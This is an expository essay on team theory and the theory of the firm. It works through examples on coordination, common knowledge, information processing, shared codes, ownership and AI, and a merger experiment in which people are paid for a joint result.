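Suppose the plants earn 10 if both use screw thread A, 7 if both use thread B, and nothing if the threads differ. When both use B, a manager who switches to A alone cuts the payoff from 7 to 0. The two managers can therefore keep using B for years, even if they agree about everything.

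Each manager can sensibly switch from B to A without being certain that the other will. If a manager thinks the other will choose A with probability q, A is worth 10q and B is worth 7(1 − q), so A is better once q exceeds 7/17, or about 41 per cent. One phone call should be enough to raise q above that. But if 300 suppliers have all tooled up for B, someone has to contact them all and set a date for the switch, and that work is a transaction cost even though nobody objects to the change.

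Radner proved in 1962 that, under some technical conditions, a team cannot get stuck in this way if its payoff is concave and smooth in the members' actions. A concave payoff is shaped like a single hill, so a step from any plan towards a better one raises the payoff at once. If the hill is also smooth, at least one member can raise the payoff alone by starting their own part of that step. The loss from mismatched paces gives a payoff of this kind, so solving each manager's problem separately gave the best rules for the team.

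An example from Arrow shows why smoothness matters, although he used it for a different purpose. Several managers each send some of their input to a joint product, whose output equals the smallest amount sent. Each manager knows only their own supply, and whatever they hold back earns a little elsewhere. Arrow proves that the best rule is a common ceiling, where every manager sends all they have up to the ceiling and keeps the rest.

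Take two managers whose supplies can be anything from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood, and let each unit held back earn 0.2. The best ceiling, x*, solves

(1 − x*/10)² = 0.4(1 − x*/10)

and is 6. Joint production then adds 1.44 on average to what the inputs would have earned elsewhere. If the managers told each other their supplies, they could send equal amounts and the gain would be 2.00, so the information is worth 0.56. But if both use a ceiling of 3, the gain is only 1.17, and neither can improve on it alone because any extra input would have nothing to match it. The payoff here is a hill with a sharp ridge, and the managers can only climb the ridge together. Experimenters have since put paid volunteers in much the same position.

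### How sure the members have to be

To leave thread B together, each manager has to rely on the other to move. If their plan also has to be common knowledge, so that each knows that the other knows, and so on, they can't achieve that over an unreliable connection. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and it became the first distributed computing problem to be proved unsolvable.

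Two generals camp on separate hills and can win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and B receives it. But A does not know this, so B sends a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to acknowledge it.

No number of confirmations is enough if neither general will risk attacking alone. Suppose a plan ensured that neither did, and consider the attack under that plan that follows the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if it did not arrive, or the sender would attack alone. Both would therefore attack with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that this attack followed the fewest. The only exception is a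 plan to attack without any messages, which the problem assumes the generals do not have.

In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses proved the point in terms of knowledge. If the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. Messengers who may not arrive cannot create common knowledge, so under a correct plan neither general ever attacks, as *Common knowledge revisited* states. This holds even though the generals want the same thing and neither doubts the other's loyalty.

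Most teams can ignore this result, because they don't need a guarantee. Suppose a joint attack is worth 10, a lone attack costs 100, and a messenger gets through 99 times in 100. If A attacks after sending the order and B attacks after receiving it, the expected payoff is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

which is much better than staying in camp. A second messenger on an independent route raises it to 9.99, and a third adds only about 0.01. The generals should stop adding messengers when the next one costs more than it is worth. The stakes do matter. If a lone attack cost 1,000, a single messenger would give an expected payoff of −0.1, and the generals would need the second one before they could sensibly attack at all.

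*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes common knowledge as necessary for perfect coordination. To analyze imperfect coordination, theorists replace "knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "believes with probability p". *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that this replacement can produce very different concepts, depending on the original definition.

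When small errors do little harm, near-certainty is almost as good as certainty. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Dessein and Santos in which a message gets through with probability p and the sender never learns whether it did. Applied to the two plants, with only the parts manager sending, the best pace for the part plant is 2x₁/(4 − p) and the expected loss is

1/2 + (2 − p)/(4 − p)

With a perfect connection the loss is 0.833. If one message in a hundred goes missing, it is 0.836.

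### The time it takes to think

In the models so far, managers use every message as soon as it arrives. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, instead treats managers as information processors of limited capacity. He judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long they take to turn information into a decision.

Suppose four reports have to be combined into one total, and reading a report or a colleague's subtotal takes an hour. One person working alone finishes after four hours. If an assistant reads two reports while the boss reads the other two, the boss can add the assistant's subtotal in the third hour. The answer comes an hour sooner but takes five hours of work instead of four. In Radner's fastest designs, even the person at the top reads raw reports, because otherwise they would sit idle waiting for subordinates.

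If new reports keep arriving, a more familiar pyramid is better in the model from *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994). The paper studies organisations in which people save time by specialising in one type of information but lose some of that time absorbing what others send. In the pyramid, two assistants read two reports each, and the boss reads only their subtotals. This takes four hours from start to finish and six hours of work, but nobody is busy for more than two hours, so the office can start a new batch every two hours.

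Hiring more people cannot remove the delay. With 1,000 reports, one reader needs 1,000 hours. An unlimited staff still needs 11, because a total can cover only one report after the first hour, and each further hour can at most double that number. A total can therefore cover at most 512 reports after ten hours and 1,024 after eleven.

Meanwhile the plants' conditions change. Suppose each plant's best pace has a correlation of 0.9 with its best pace an hour earlier. An instant exchange of x₁ and x₂ is worth 0.33, as before. After d hours of processing, the old figures predict only a share 0.9²ᵈ of the current variance in best pace, so the exchange is worth 0.33 × 0.9²ᵈ. That is 0.18 after three hours, 0.14 after four and 0.03 after eleven.

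This gives a reason to split up decisions even when everyone agrees. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) leaves incentives aside and considers an office that has to forecast the total of many changing quantities, such as demand from its sales offices. A bigger office can benefit because independent ups and downs partly cancel out, and because news about one market may help to forecast another. But adding its divisions' forecasts together takes time, so the total rests on older data than a small office would use. Under some of the paper's assumptions, the advantages outweigh this delay and bigger is always better. Under others, costs per unit eventually rise with size. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that the best hierarchies for allocating resources become smaller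 as conditions change faster.

Learning takes time as well as reading, and Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, starts from there. It would be wasteful for every press operator to learn how to fix a fault that occurs once in ten years. Operators therefore learn the common problems and pass the rest to an expert, who can afford to learn rare ones because many operators bring them. If each operator meets one problem a day and can solve 80 per cent of them, and each question takes the expert a tenth of a day, one expert can serve

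1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50

operators. If the operators learn enough to solve 90 per cent, the expert can serve 100.

The model produces a pyramid with the most knowledgeable people at the top, even though its members have no conflicting interests. It predicts that operators will handle more problems themselves when technology makes learning easier, but will learn less and ask for help more often when technology makes communication easier. The hierarchy is useful because people often cannot tell what kind of problem they have until someone has looked at it. When they can tell, they go straight to a specialist, as they do when they hire a lawyer.

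### Plans too numerous to compare

Someone also has to find the rules that a team should follow. This took a few lines of algebra for the two plants, but they are an unusually easy case. Radner showed that the best rules are simple multiples of what each member sees when the payoff is quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed. No such shortcut exists in general, and according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

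Hans Witsenhausen found in 1968 that even quadratic costs and normal distributions do not guarantee that the best rules are simple once one member's action affects what another sees. In his example, the first person observes a quantity exactly and can adjust it at a cost. The second person tries to cancel the adjusted quantity but sees it only through noise. The first person's action therefore also works as a message, and Witsenhausen showed that a rule exploiting this can beat every linear rule. For example, a part plant might round its parts to a few widely spaced sizes so that the assembly plant can identify each size from a rough measurement.

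Planning over several days is harder still. Suppose that every morning each manager gets one of two signals, then picks one of two actions based on that signal and all their own earlier ones. A three-day plan has to cover 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible histories, so each manager has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, plans to choose from, and the team has about 268 million pairs of plans. For five days it has about 2 × 10³⁷. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that the problem is NEXP-complete for two decision-makers with a common payoff and separate partial observations, which means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A single decision-maker who sees the whole state doesn't face this difficulty.

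These results concern the worst case and the search for the best plan, so they do not show that ordinary teams do badly or that a decent plan is hard to find. Most managers would never look for the best pair among 10³⁷, and would settle on something like a standing order with a phone number for emergencies. The proofs do rule out the idea that clever people with one goal, or fast computers, could always work out their best joint plan in advance and then never need to talk. They also suggest that messages have the second benefit of making planning easier. If the managers pool their signals every morning, they have less to plan for, because neither has to guess what the other has seen.

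### Who should sit together, and who should think alike

Since messages take time, it matters which people can exchange them easily. Jacques Crémer studied this in 1980, in a model that Garicano and Prat summarise. Units in the same division see each other's conditions before they decide how much to transfer, while transfers between divisions must be fixed in advance. The best grouping of units minimises the variance of the transfers between divisions.

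How much coordination a flow needs depends on how unpredictable it is, not on its size in itself. Suppose a paint shop receives about 100 parts a week from the press shop, give or take 40, and sends 500 to assembly, give or take 5. If it can share an office with only one of them, it should be the press shop, since a standing order can cover the 500 parts sent to assembly.

Sometimes every way of grouping employees separates people who need to coordinate. Qian, Roland and Xu compare firms organised by product with firms organised by function. A car's engine has to fit its body, so it helps to group the people who work on one car. But using the same transmission in every car saves money, so it also helps to group all the transmission engineers. Dessein and Santos consider instead giving one person several jobs, so that those jobs can be coordinated without messages. They find that this is worthwhile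 when local conditions are unpredictable, although the firm loses some of the benefits of specialisation.

Andrea Prat asked in 2002 whether the members of a team should see the world in the same way. They should if their actions are complements, meaning that one person's action is worth more when another's matches it. If their actions are substitutes, the team should be varied, provided that both types of worker are equally good.

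For example, suppose two managers must choose between two models, and earn 10 if both choose the right one and nothing otherwise. Each reads the market correctly 80 per cent of the time. If they use the same method, they are right or wrong together and earn 8 on average. If their errors are independent, both are right only 64 per cent of the time, and they earn 6.4 on average. Suppose instead that they inspect parts for cracks, and each finds 80 per cent of them. Two inspectors with the same blind spots find 80 per cent between them, while two whose errors are independent find 96 per cent. Crémer reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about whether members should share the same knowledge, and Ui extends it to some organisations whose members have different goals.

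Even honest, well-meaning reviewers need a rule for combining their opinions. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations that accept a project if any one reviewer approves it with organisations that require every reviewer to approve. Suppose two reviewers each independently pass 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones get through. If both must approve, 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones do. Even when its members share the same goal, a team has to choose between accepting more bad projects and rejecting more good ones, and has to spend resources on the second review.

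### Prices that nobody pays

People who share a payoff have no reason to charge each other, but they may still want to use prices to share information. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its users need to know that they should use less of it, but not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. They can learn what they need to know from a higher price.

Suppose k tonnes of steel are worth 30k − k²/2 to the part plant and 20k − k²/2 to the assembly plant. At a price of λ per tonne, the plants would order 30 − λ and 20 − λ. If the supply is 40 tonnes, a price of 5 makes the orders equal the supply, and the plants take 25 and 15. If a furnace fails and only 30 tonnes are available, the price rises to 10 and they take 20 and 10, the division that creates the most value. The steel office could send the same price to 100 plants. No money has to change hands,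 so nobody gains by arguing about the price.

The right price is hard to find when the office does not know what steel is worth to each plant. In textbook accounts, the office announces a price, receives orders, adjusts the price and repeats this until supply equals demand. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) study what happens if the office stops after one round, building on work by Marschak and Leonid Hurwicz that treats prices and demands as messages. In their model, each enterprise manager knows their own production conditions, and a resource manager knows the total supply. The resource manager announces a price, the others reply with their demands, and then everyone decides.

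With quadratic production functions, this works exactly as well as having every enterprise send the resource manager a full description of its conditions. It does less well than telling everybody everything, but the percentage loss approaches zero as the number of enterprises grows. But the best rules do not tell enterprises to maximise profit at any common price, so the team uses prices without behaving like a market. Groves and Radner suggest imagining the managers as computers, connected by channels of limited capacity, that an engineer has to program for the good of the whole system.

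Other results for large teams support the same conclusion. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compare two arrangements in which the person who allocates resources has full information. In one of them, local managers know only their own conditions. Groves and Hart, in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, go further and let each enterprise send one demand based only on what it knows locally, then receive exactly what it asked for until the resource runs out. With suitably calculated demands, output per enterprise still approaches the best possible level as the number of enterprises grows. Intuitively, many local surprises cancel out in a large group, so nobody needs to hear about each one.

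Two plants are a small group, and much of what they have to settle, such as where the bolt holes should go, can't be conveyed by a price the way a shortage of steel can. Even when they only have to settle quantities, using prices may not reduce the amount of information they send. In Arrow's example with the common ceiling, the usual price procedure makes every manager reveal their whole supply in the first round, which is all the information they have to send.

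### The same losses under one owner or two

The loss from mismatched paces depends on x₁, x₂ and the two managers' actions, not on who owns the plants. If the owner of both plants sold one to someone with the same payoff, the managers would follow the same rules and send the same messages, and the expected loss would still be 0.83 with one message and 0.67 with two. The 11 hours of reading, the expert's 50 operators, the best grouping of the shops and the number of possible plans would also stay the same.

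Van Zandt and Radner define a firm as an enterprise that makes decisions together, not as a legal entity. In their example, two farmers buy a large tractor and start cultivating their land as one farm. The farmers now have to pool what they know about the soil and wait for each other's information, even if each still owns their own fields. Van Zandt and Radner add that most other models of how organisations grow also equate the firm with some group that shares information, which they call ad hoc.

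As with Hodgson's misunderstandings, a merger would help only if it made communication cheaper. Suppose each message costs 0.10 within a company and 0.25 between companies, perhaps because colleagues share a code. A single company would exchange both messages and lose 0.87, including the cost of the messages. Two companies would send none and lose 1.00, so merging would save 0.13.

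## Theory: whether knowledge and language can fix a firm's boundary

Team theory does not explain why two plants would communicate more easily once they have the same owner. Several economists and management scholars have proposed reasons based on who knows how to do the work and what words people use to discuss it.

### Telling people what to do instead of teaching them

Harold Demsetz argued in 1988 that people can use specialised knowledge without learning it if someone who has learned it tells them what to do, which he called direction. Suppose a metallurgist at the assembly plant knows how hard to press each grade of steel. Teaching this to a press operator takes 300 hours and giving one instruction takes three minutes, so instructions take less time in total until the operator has needed 6,000 of them. The metallurgist can also direct ten operators after learning the subject once, whereas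 teaching all ten would take 3,000 hours.

Love (2005), in *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm*, uses direction to build a theory of the firm that does not depend on opportunism. As Love explains, Demsetz thought that direction also helps to determine which stages of production a firm takes on. A company can pass on the benefit of its knowledge by selling something that is easier to use than to make. The buyer of a drill bit does not have to understand steel, so one firm can easily make the bit and another use it. Production is harder to split between firms at a point where the buyer would keep needing instructions. Kathleen Conner and C. K. Prahalad's 1996 theory has much the same mechanism, in which a subordinate acts on the manager's judgement instead of their own.

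Direction is especially useful when nobody knows in advance which instructions the work will need, as in Simon's model of employment. In 1997, Birger Wernerfelt compared such employment, as a way of handling changes, with negotiating each change as it comes up and with agreeing on a price list in advance.

Suppose it takes an hour to discuss a change, half an hour to put a possible change on a list, and five hours to set up an agreement that one side will follow the other's orders. Once a change is on the list or covered by the agreement, ordering it takes three minutes. If there are 100 possible changes but only two happen in a year, discussion is quickest, at two hours. If 200 changes happen, discussion takes 200 hours, the list takes 60 and the agreement takes 15. If those 200 changes are of only five possible kinds, the list takes 12.5 hours, slightly less than the agreement.

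In a comment on Foss's (2010) blog post *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm*, the economist Scott Masten objected that Wernerfelt's costs include those of negotiating and resolving conflicts. Foss replied that the basic idea would hold even without those costs. The example supports Foss, since people could spend all the hours working out what to do, with no price to settle. Wernerfelt also pointed out that volunteers and the crew of a racing yacht accept orders, although they have little to quarrel about.

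### Know-how and belonging

Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander argued in 1992 that firms exist because they are social communities with shared ways of organising work that no member could supply alone. Their later paper *What Firms Do?* (1996) adds a role for identity. Specialisation makes people more productive but makes communication and coordination harder. People who identify with the same firm learn its working rules, which makes both easier. For example, someone who feels part of the press shop soon learns that a chalk mark on a crate means "measure these again". Identity can also lead members to reject a useful practice or a promising business because it does not fit their idea of the firm.

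In *Transaction Costs, Production Costs, and the Passage of Time*, Langlois (1995) criticises economists for treating production as a set of blueprints that any company can follow. Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, described a light-bulb machine that Hungarians could not get to work, though an identical one ran perfectly in Austria. When companies' abilities differ like this, they have to spend time finding, teaching and persuading each other. Langlois calls the costs of acquiring and coordinating productive knowledge "dynamic transaction costs".

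They can lead a company into a business it would rather have left to others. Bowmar made light-emitting diodes but could not interest manufacturers of large calculators in them, so it designed a pocket calculator itself. It became famous for its calculators but went out of business a few years later.

### Codes

A code is a shared vocabulary that shortens messages within a group. Arrow observed in 1974 that an organisation can choose a code to suit its own work. He also thought authority was useful because it saves people from exchanging all the information behind a joint decision.

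*Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) gives an example of what can happen when codes differ. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters in Iraq's no-fly zone, killing everyone aboard. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaking the zone's rules, and the fighter pilots did not expect any American helicopters there. The two services also used an abbreviation for the area in opposite senses and understood the signals that identify friendly aircraft differently.

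In the paper's model, a salesman meets clients with various problems and describes each problem to an engineer, who then has to find out exactly what is wrong. Neither can learn more than K words. If word k covers nₖ problems and the salesman uses it with probability pₖ, the expected cost of diagnosis is

D = Σ pₖ d(nₖ)

where d is larger for words that cover more problems. The best code uses narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones.

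For example, suppose operators at the two plants report faults by switching on a red or a green lamp. There are three kinds of fault. At the part plant, 80 per cent are cracks, 10 per cent dents and 10 per cent burrs. At the assembly plant, 80 per cent are burrs, 10 per cent dents and 10 per cent cracks. A repairer has to check for every fault that the colour could mean. These are the best codes for each plant on its own:

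| Lamp | Part plant | Assembly plant |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Crack | Burr |
| Green | Dent or burr | Dent or crack |

With its own code, each plant needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 checks per fault. If the assembly plant adopts the part plant's code, it needs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. The average across both plants is then 1.55, the same as if the part plant adopted the assembly plant's code instead. Selfish managers would each want the other to switch, but managers with a common payoff would not mind which plant did.

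A shared code lets the repairers help each other, since the model assumes that nobody can learn both codes. Suppose that each plant has either two faults or none on any day, with equal probability, and that its repairer can fix one fault a day. Working separately, the two repairers fix an average of one fault a day between them. If they can help each other, both are busy whenever either plant has faults, and they fix 1.5. Suppose each fault they fix is worth £100:

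| Arrangement | Faults fixed per day | Checks per fault | Daily gain if a check costs £40 | Daily gain if a check costs £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two codes, no help | 1.0 | 1.20 | £52.00 | £40.00 |
| One shared code | 1.5 | 1.55 | £57.00 | £33.75 |
| Two codes and a translator | 1.5 | 1.43 | £64.00, less the translator's pay | £42.50, less the translator's pay |

The shared code is better than two codes without a translator if a check costs less than about £44. It also becomes more attractive when the plants have more opportunities to help each other, or when their faults are more alike. A translator finds out what is wrong and passes it on in the other plant's code, so each plant can keep the code that suits it. Crémer and colleagues see this as one purpose of a manager. In the example, a translator is the best choice if they cost less than £7 a day when a check costs £40, or less than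 £2.50 a day when a check costs £50.

In the model, an engineer who serves two salesmen never does better by learning a few special words from each than by sharing one language with both. Suppose there are six kinds of problem and the engineer can learn five words. If one salesman uses three words that cover two problems each, and the other uses two words that cover three each, no word identifies a single kind of problem. If all three people learn the same five words, four problems can have their own word and only two have to share one. Crémer and colleagues call this result "too strong", because real engineers may be able to learn more words than salesmen, but they think the benefit of adding dialects falls quickly.

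The paper treats services that share a code as an integrated firm, and concludes that limits on what people can learn also limit what a firm does. But the Army and the Air Force both belong to the US government, so separate codes can divide people who have the same owner. Crémer and colleagues also describe the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre whose scientists and engineers could not understand each other's technical language. In 2002 and 2003 the institute developed a common language from the vocabulary of statistical process control. According to the paper, which cites an interview with one of the institute's directors, coordination improved and managers spent less time on it. The institute was a single organisation throughout, so the common language changed the division between its groups without changing the organisation's boundary.

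### The same arrangements under two owners

If a firm with one owner can use two codes, separate owners can also share a code. Foss and Klein, who cite Oliver Hart for the view that team theory cannot explain ownership, make this objection to Kogut and Zander. They argue that in a "moral utopia" without opportunism, people could work under one factory roof, each own their machines or rent them to each other, and still develop shared ways of working. A commenter on Foss's post, srp, made a similar point about authority, arguing that people can give and follow instructions without a contract, and that restricting someone's choices only helps if they would otherwise knowingly harm the team.

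The objection applies to most of these theories. The metallurgist can telephone the press operator whoever owns the press, and a yacht's crew can obey a skipper who has borrowed the boat. The two plants can give their lamps the same meanings without merging and still get all the gains in the table. In *Codes in organizations* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, Crémer and colleagues themselves say that people also use codes with members of other organisations. Langlois also wonders whether someone could have the right to direct production without owning the firm's capital.

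Identity is harder to separate from ownership. If employees feel loyal to the company that owns their plant, a merger might make them communicate better even though it changed nothing else. Foss and Klein reply that markets can create a shared context too, as in industrial districts, where many small firms in one trade work near each other. *What Firms Do?* also suggests that the boundary between two firms may make people suspect opportunism on the other side. Staff at two plants with the same goal might then check each other's figures because they did not realise they shared it. A merger might reassure them, but so might anything else that made their common goal obvious.

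Love argues that a theory of the firm can still be about contracts when nobody is opportunistic. Contracts can specify what people should do if circumstances change, and prevent honest misunderstandings. Love cites John Finch's 2002 study of Britain's offshore oil and gas industry, a close-knit community in which deceit is hard to get away with. Oil companies there still use contracts with their engineering contractors, partly to encourage new technical solutions and pass on skills.

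However, Love excludes only guile and explicitly allows people to pursue their own interests at others' expense. An honest oil company and an honest contractor may still disagree about who should pay for a failed well. Love therefore does not assume identical interests, and the oil contracts may settle conflicts as well as coordinate work. If interests were identical, written instructions for what to do if the right steel runs out would still be useful, but nobody would need to enforce them.

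Another of Love's examples is a part that would cause huge losses if it arrived late. A company may make such a part itself even if it has many possible suppliers and none would exploit the situation. But a supplier that counted the buyer's losses as its own would hurry just as much as the buyer's staff. Making the part in-house would help only if it were faster for some other reason, such as a shorter delivery distance.

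Love mainly responds that ownership matters less than critics suppose, citing Holmström's argument that the property-rights model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Demsetz thought assets should belong to whoever has the knowledge to set the goal and check the work. If everyone has the same payoff, the person with that knowledge should make the decisions, but someone else can own the assets.

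### When partners expect different futures

Ownership can matter to people with identical interests if they have different beliefs. Langlois suggests that joint ownership could help reconcile "divergent visions of the uncertain future" even if partners always divided the gains amicably. Conner and Prahalad argue that honest partners can judge the same venture differently, because neither can fully know what the other knows.

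Suppose both plants have to retool for a new product, which will earn 10 if it sells and lose 10 if it does not. After the two owners share all their figures, the owner of the part plant thinks the product has a 70 per cent chance of selling and expects a gain of 4. The owner of the assembly plant puts the chance at 30 per cent and expects a loss of 4. Both want the same thing, but either can stop the project by refusing to retool.

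They could agree in advance to let one manager decide. But if the manager chose to go ahead, the owner of the assembly plant would believe that taking the plant back would save everyone 4. If the plants had a single owner, nobody else could take a plant back. A long lease might work too, although the assembly plant's owner would still decide anything the lease left out.

Foss and Klein's theory of entrepreneurship uses a similar idea. People cannot easily sell their judgement about an uncertain business, so they buy assets and try out the idea themselves. Bowmar's calculator seems to fit this account, since Bowmar's potential customers did not see what the company saw in the diodes. The argument would not apply to a team in Marschak and Radner's sense if its members share the same beliefs, as they do in Radner's definition. It also requires a disagreement that more conversation would not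 resolve at a reasonable cost.

### Whether AI favours central ownership

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI will make central control more attractive by turning local know-how into data that a company can copy and move, and by letting headquarters process more information. For example, a café manager may know from experience what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but a system trained on sales records could give that knowledge to the chain's head office.

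The formal argument uses the property-rights theory of the firm. A headquarters and two local managers make investments that no contract can specify, then bargain over what the investments produce. Each party receives its Shapley value, the average of what it would add to the groups it could join. The two managers cannot form a group without headquarters.

Let G be the value of one more unit of a manager's investment when all three parties work together, and v its value when the manager and headquarters have only the local asset. Having both assets multiplies v by λ, and a manager working alone with the local asset can obtain a share α of v. The manager's return on the extra unit is

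G/3 + λv/6 if headquarters owns both assets

G/3 + v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns the local asset

Central ownership therefore gives the manager more reason to invest if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more when it owns the assets, so central ownership is better overall when this condition holds. For example, if G = 12, v = 6 and λ = 2, the manager receives 6.0 under central ownership, compared with 5.6 under local ownership if α = 0.2 and 6.5 if α = 0.5.

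With a common payoff, the manager would count the full 12 under either kind of ownership. The multiplier λ and the share α affect the choice of owner only through what the parties could get if they did not all cooperate. They all cooperate in the end, so G is the same whoever owns the assets.

The results about AI depend on bargaining in the same way. If a manager's know-how cannot be transferred, headquarters gains nothing from owning a second café that it does not know how to run. The λ in the first formula disappears, and it is better for the manager to own the local asset. If AI makes the know-how transferable, λ returns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their assets. Central ownership is then better if

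λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α = 0.2, raising K from five to ten lowers the required λ from about 2.5 to 1.2. But here too, K changes only what headquarters and a manager could achieve without the others. None of these results would give people with a common payoff a reason to prefer one owner.

Most of the reasons for thinking that AI could centralise decisions would still apply if everyone's interests were identical, because they do not depend on conflict. A company with ten plants needs ten links if each plant reports to headquarters, but 90 one-way links if each plant writes to every other. A headquarters that can read more reports can coordinate more plants. There would still be reasons to leave some decisions to people or machines on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare cases, which leave little data to learn from, and spacecraft on Mars, which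 cannot wait minutes for a signal from Earth.

These considerations affect who should make decisions, which is a separate question from who should own the assets. In 1991, Walmart launched Retail Link, which produced orders for each store and shared live sales data with suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present it as an example of centralisation, but the data passed between separately owned companies.

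In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) also expect AI to make coordination cheaper, but they predict smaller, more specialised firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly. If n service providers connect to one shared standard, they need about n connections instead of roughly n². Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds such infrastructure, accept that large firms could return if the standards become proprietary or legal liability becomes centralised. AI can make messages cheaper both within and between companies, and the forecasts differ partly because they emphasise different savings. If the plants shared one payoff, neither saving would determine who should own them.

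### Reasons that come from outsiders

The managers of two plants may agree about everything and still want the plants to be separate companies because of how outsiders treat them. One reason is limited liability. Suppose each plant is worth £10 million and the part plant has a 2 per cent chance of an explosion that does £30 million of damage. If the plants are one company, the victims can claim against assets worth £20 million. If they are two, the victims may have a claim on only £10 million. Separation then saves the plants' owners £200,000 on average, all of it at the victims' expense.

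Creditors may also prefer separate companies. A bank that lends money for new presses may not want the assembly plant's creditors to have a claim on the presses if the assembly business fails. The bank also has only one plant's accounts to check if the companies are separate, so it may offer a cheaper loan.

The sales tax that Coase discussed gives companies a reason to merge, but a lower tax rate for small companies gives them a reason to stay separate. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on the first £1 million of profit and 25 per cent on the rest. Two companies that each make £1 million pay £200,000 in total, while a single company making £2 million pays £350,000. Staying separate therefore saves £150,000, unless the law stops businesses from splitting up to save tax.

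Regulators can also keep companies apart. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control, rules that force companies to separate parts of their business, and limits on combining data. Merger control may require owners who are independent of each other. But one parent company can often limit its liability or satisfy a lender by putting each plant in its own subsidiary, so liability and lenders' demands explain separate legal companies better than separate ultimate owners.

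Most of these reasons would disappear if the outsiders also shared the plants' payoff. The plants would count the victims' losses and the government's lost taxes as their own. The bank would still need to know how the part plant was doing, but separate accounts within one company would provide that information.

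## Laboratory experiments with people paid for a joint result

In team theory, people who share a goal still have to spend time on messages, but the theory does not predict how much time real people would need. Experimenters can measure that time by paying everyone in a group for the same result, so that nobody earns more by misleading or delaying the others. Equal pay only approximates identical interests, because a participant may still dislike talking or want to look clever.

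### Two small firms with different words

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, gave pairs of students the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the manager, learned which eight pictures to select and in what order, and described them to the other, the employee. They swapped roles every round. If a round took t seconds, each student earned

1 − t/300 dollars

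so both earned 20 cents for a round of 240 seconds and 80 cents for one of 60.

Picking up a photograph takes only a moment, so the pairs spent nearly all of this time communicating. One pair first described a picture by its three people, two computers, charts, ties and short blond hair. A few rounds later, they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

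After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two pairs. One student became the permanent manager of both their old partner and a student from the other pair, and the fourth student dropped out. These are the average times in the 11 sessions:

| Stage | Seconds per round |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 249 |
| Round 10 | 95 |
| Round 20 | 48 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| Rounds 1 to 5 after the merger | 111 |
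| Rounds 6 to 10 after the merger | 61 |

The size of the merged group does not explain the delay, because five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs. The merger also slowed the manager's old partner, who needed 114 seconds in the first round, while the newcomer needed 146. By the fourth round, both needed about 80 seconds.

In the last five rounds before the merger, the pairs had averaged 52 seconds. The merged groups averaged 86 seconds over their ten rounds, so the merger added an average of 340 seconds, or nearly six minutes, per group. But three people now did the work of four. If everyone earned a fixed wage, the merger would lower the wage cost of a round once the round took less than 52/0.75, or about 69 seconds. The groups reached that speed in the sixth round.

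Before the merger, both members of a pair earned the same amount. Afterwards, each employee's pay depended on their own time, and the manager received the average of the two employees' pay. The manager's original partner could therefore gain if the manager kept using the old code and left the new employee to guess. But the manager gained equally from a second saved by either employee, and both employees became slower, so this conflict of interest probably explains little of the delay.

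The students also expected the merger to go better than it did. Beforehand, they saw both pairs' past times and guessed how long the merged group would take. The average guess was 69 seconds, and 33 of the 43 usable guesses were too low. A student could earn up to $10 for an accurate guess, but only if they turned out to be the one left out.

Many students blamed each other for the difficulty. Students who had joined the other firm rated their old partner's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. In one session the newcomer asked whether a picture had a cupboard in the back, which was how her old firm had identified it. The manager snapped, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" The picture had both, but someone overhearing them might have thought they wanted different things. In a comment on Foss's post, srp makes a similar point about real organisations, where a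 mismatch between tasks may come from poor coordination, missing knowledge, different readings of the official priorities, or a conflict of interest.

The experiment shows that different codes can slow a merged group even when nobody has much to gain from the delay, but it cannot show how long the delay would be in a real company. Weber and Camerer expect real firms to have more trouble, because their cultures differ in many more ways. But real colleagues can prepare. A couple of participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged group began, which might have saved them much of the six minutes.

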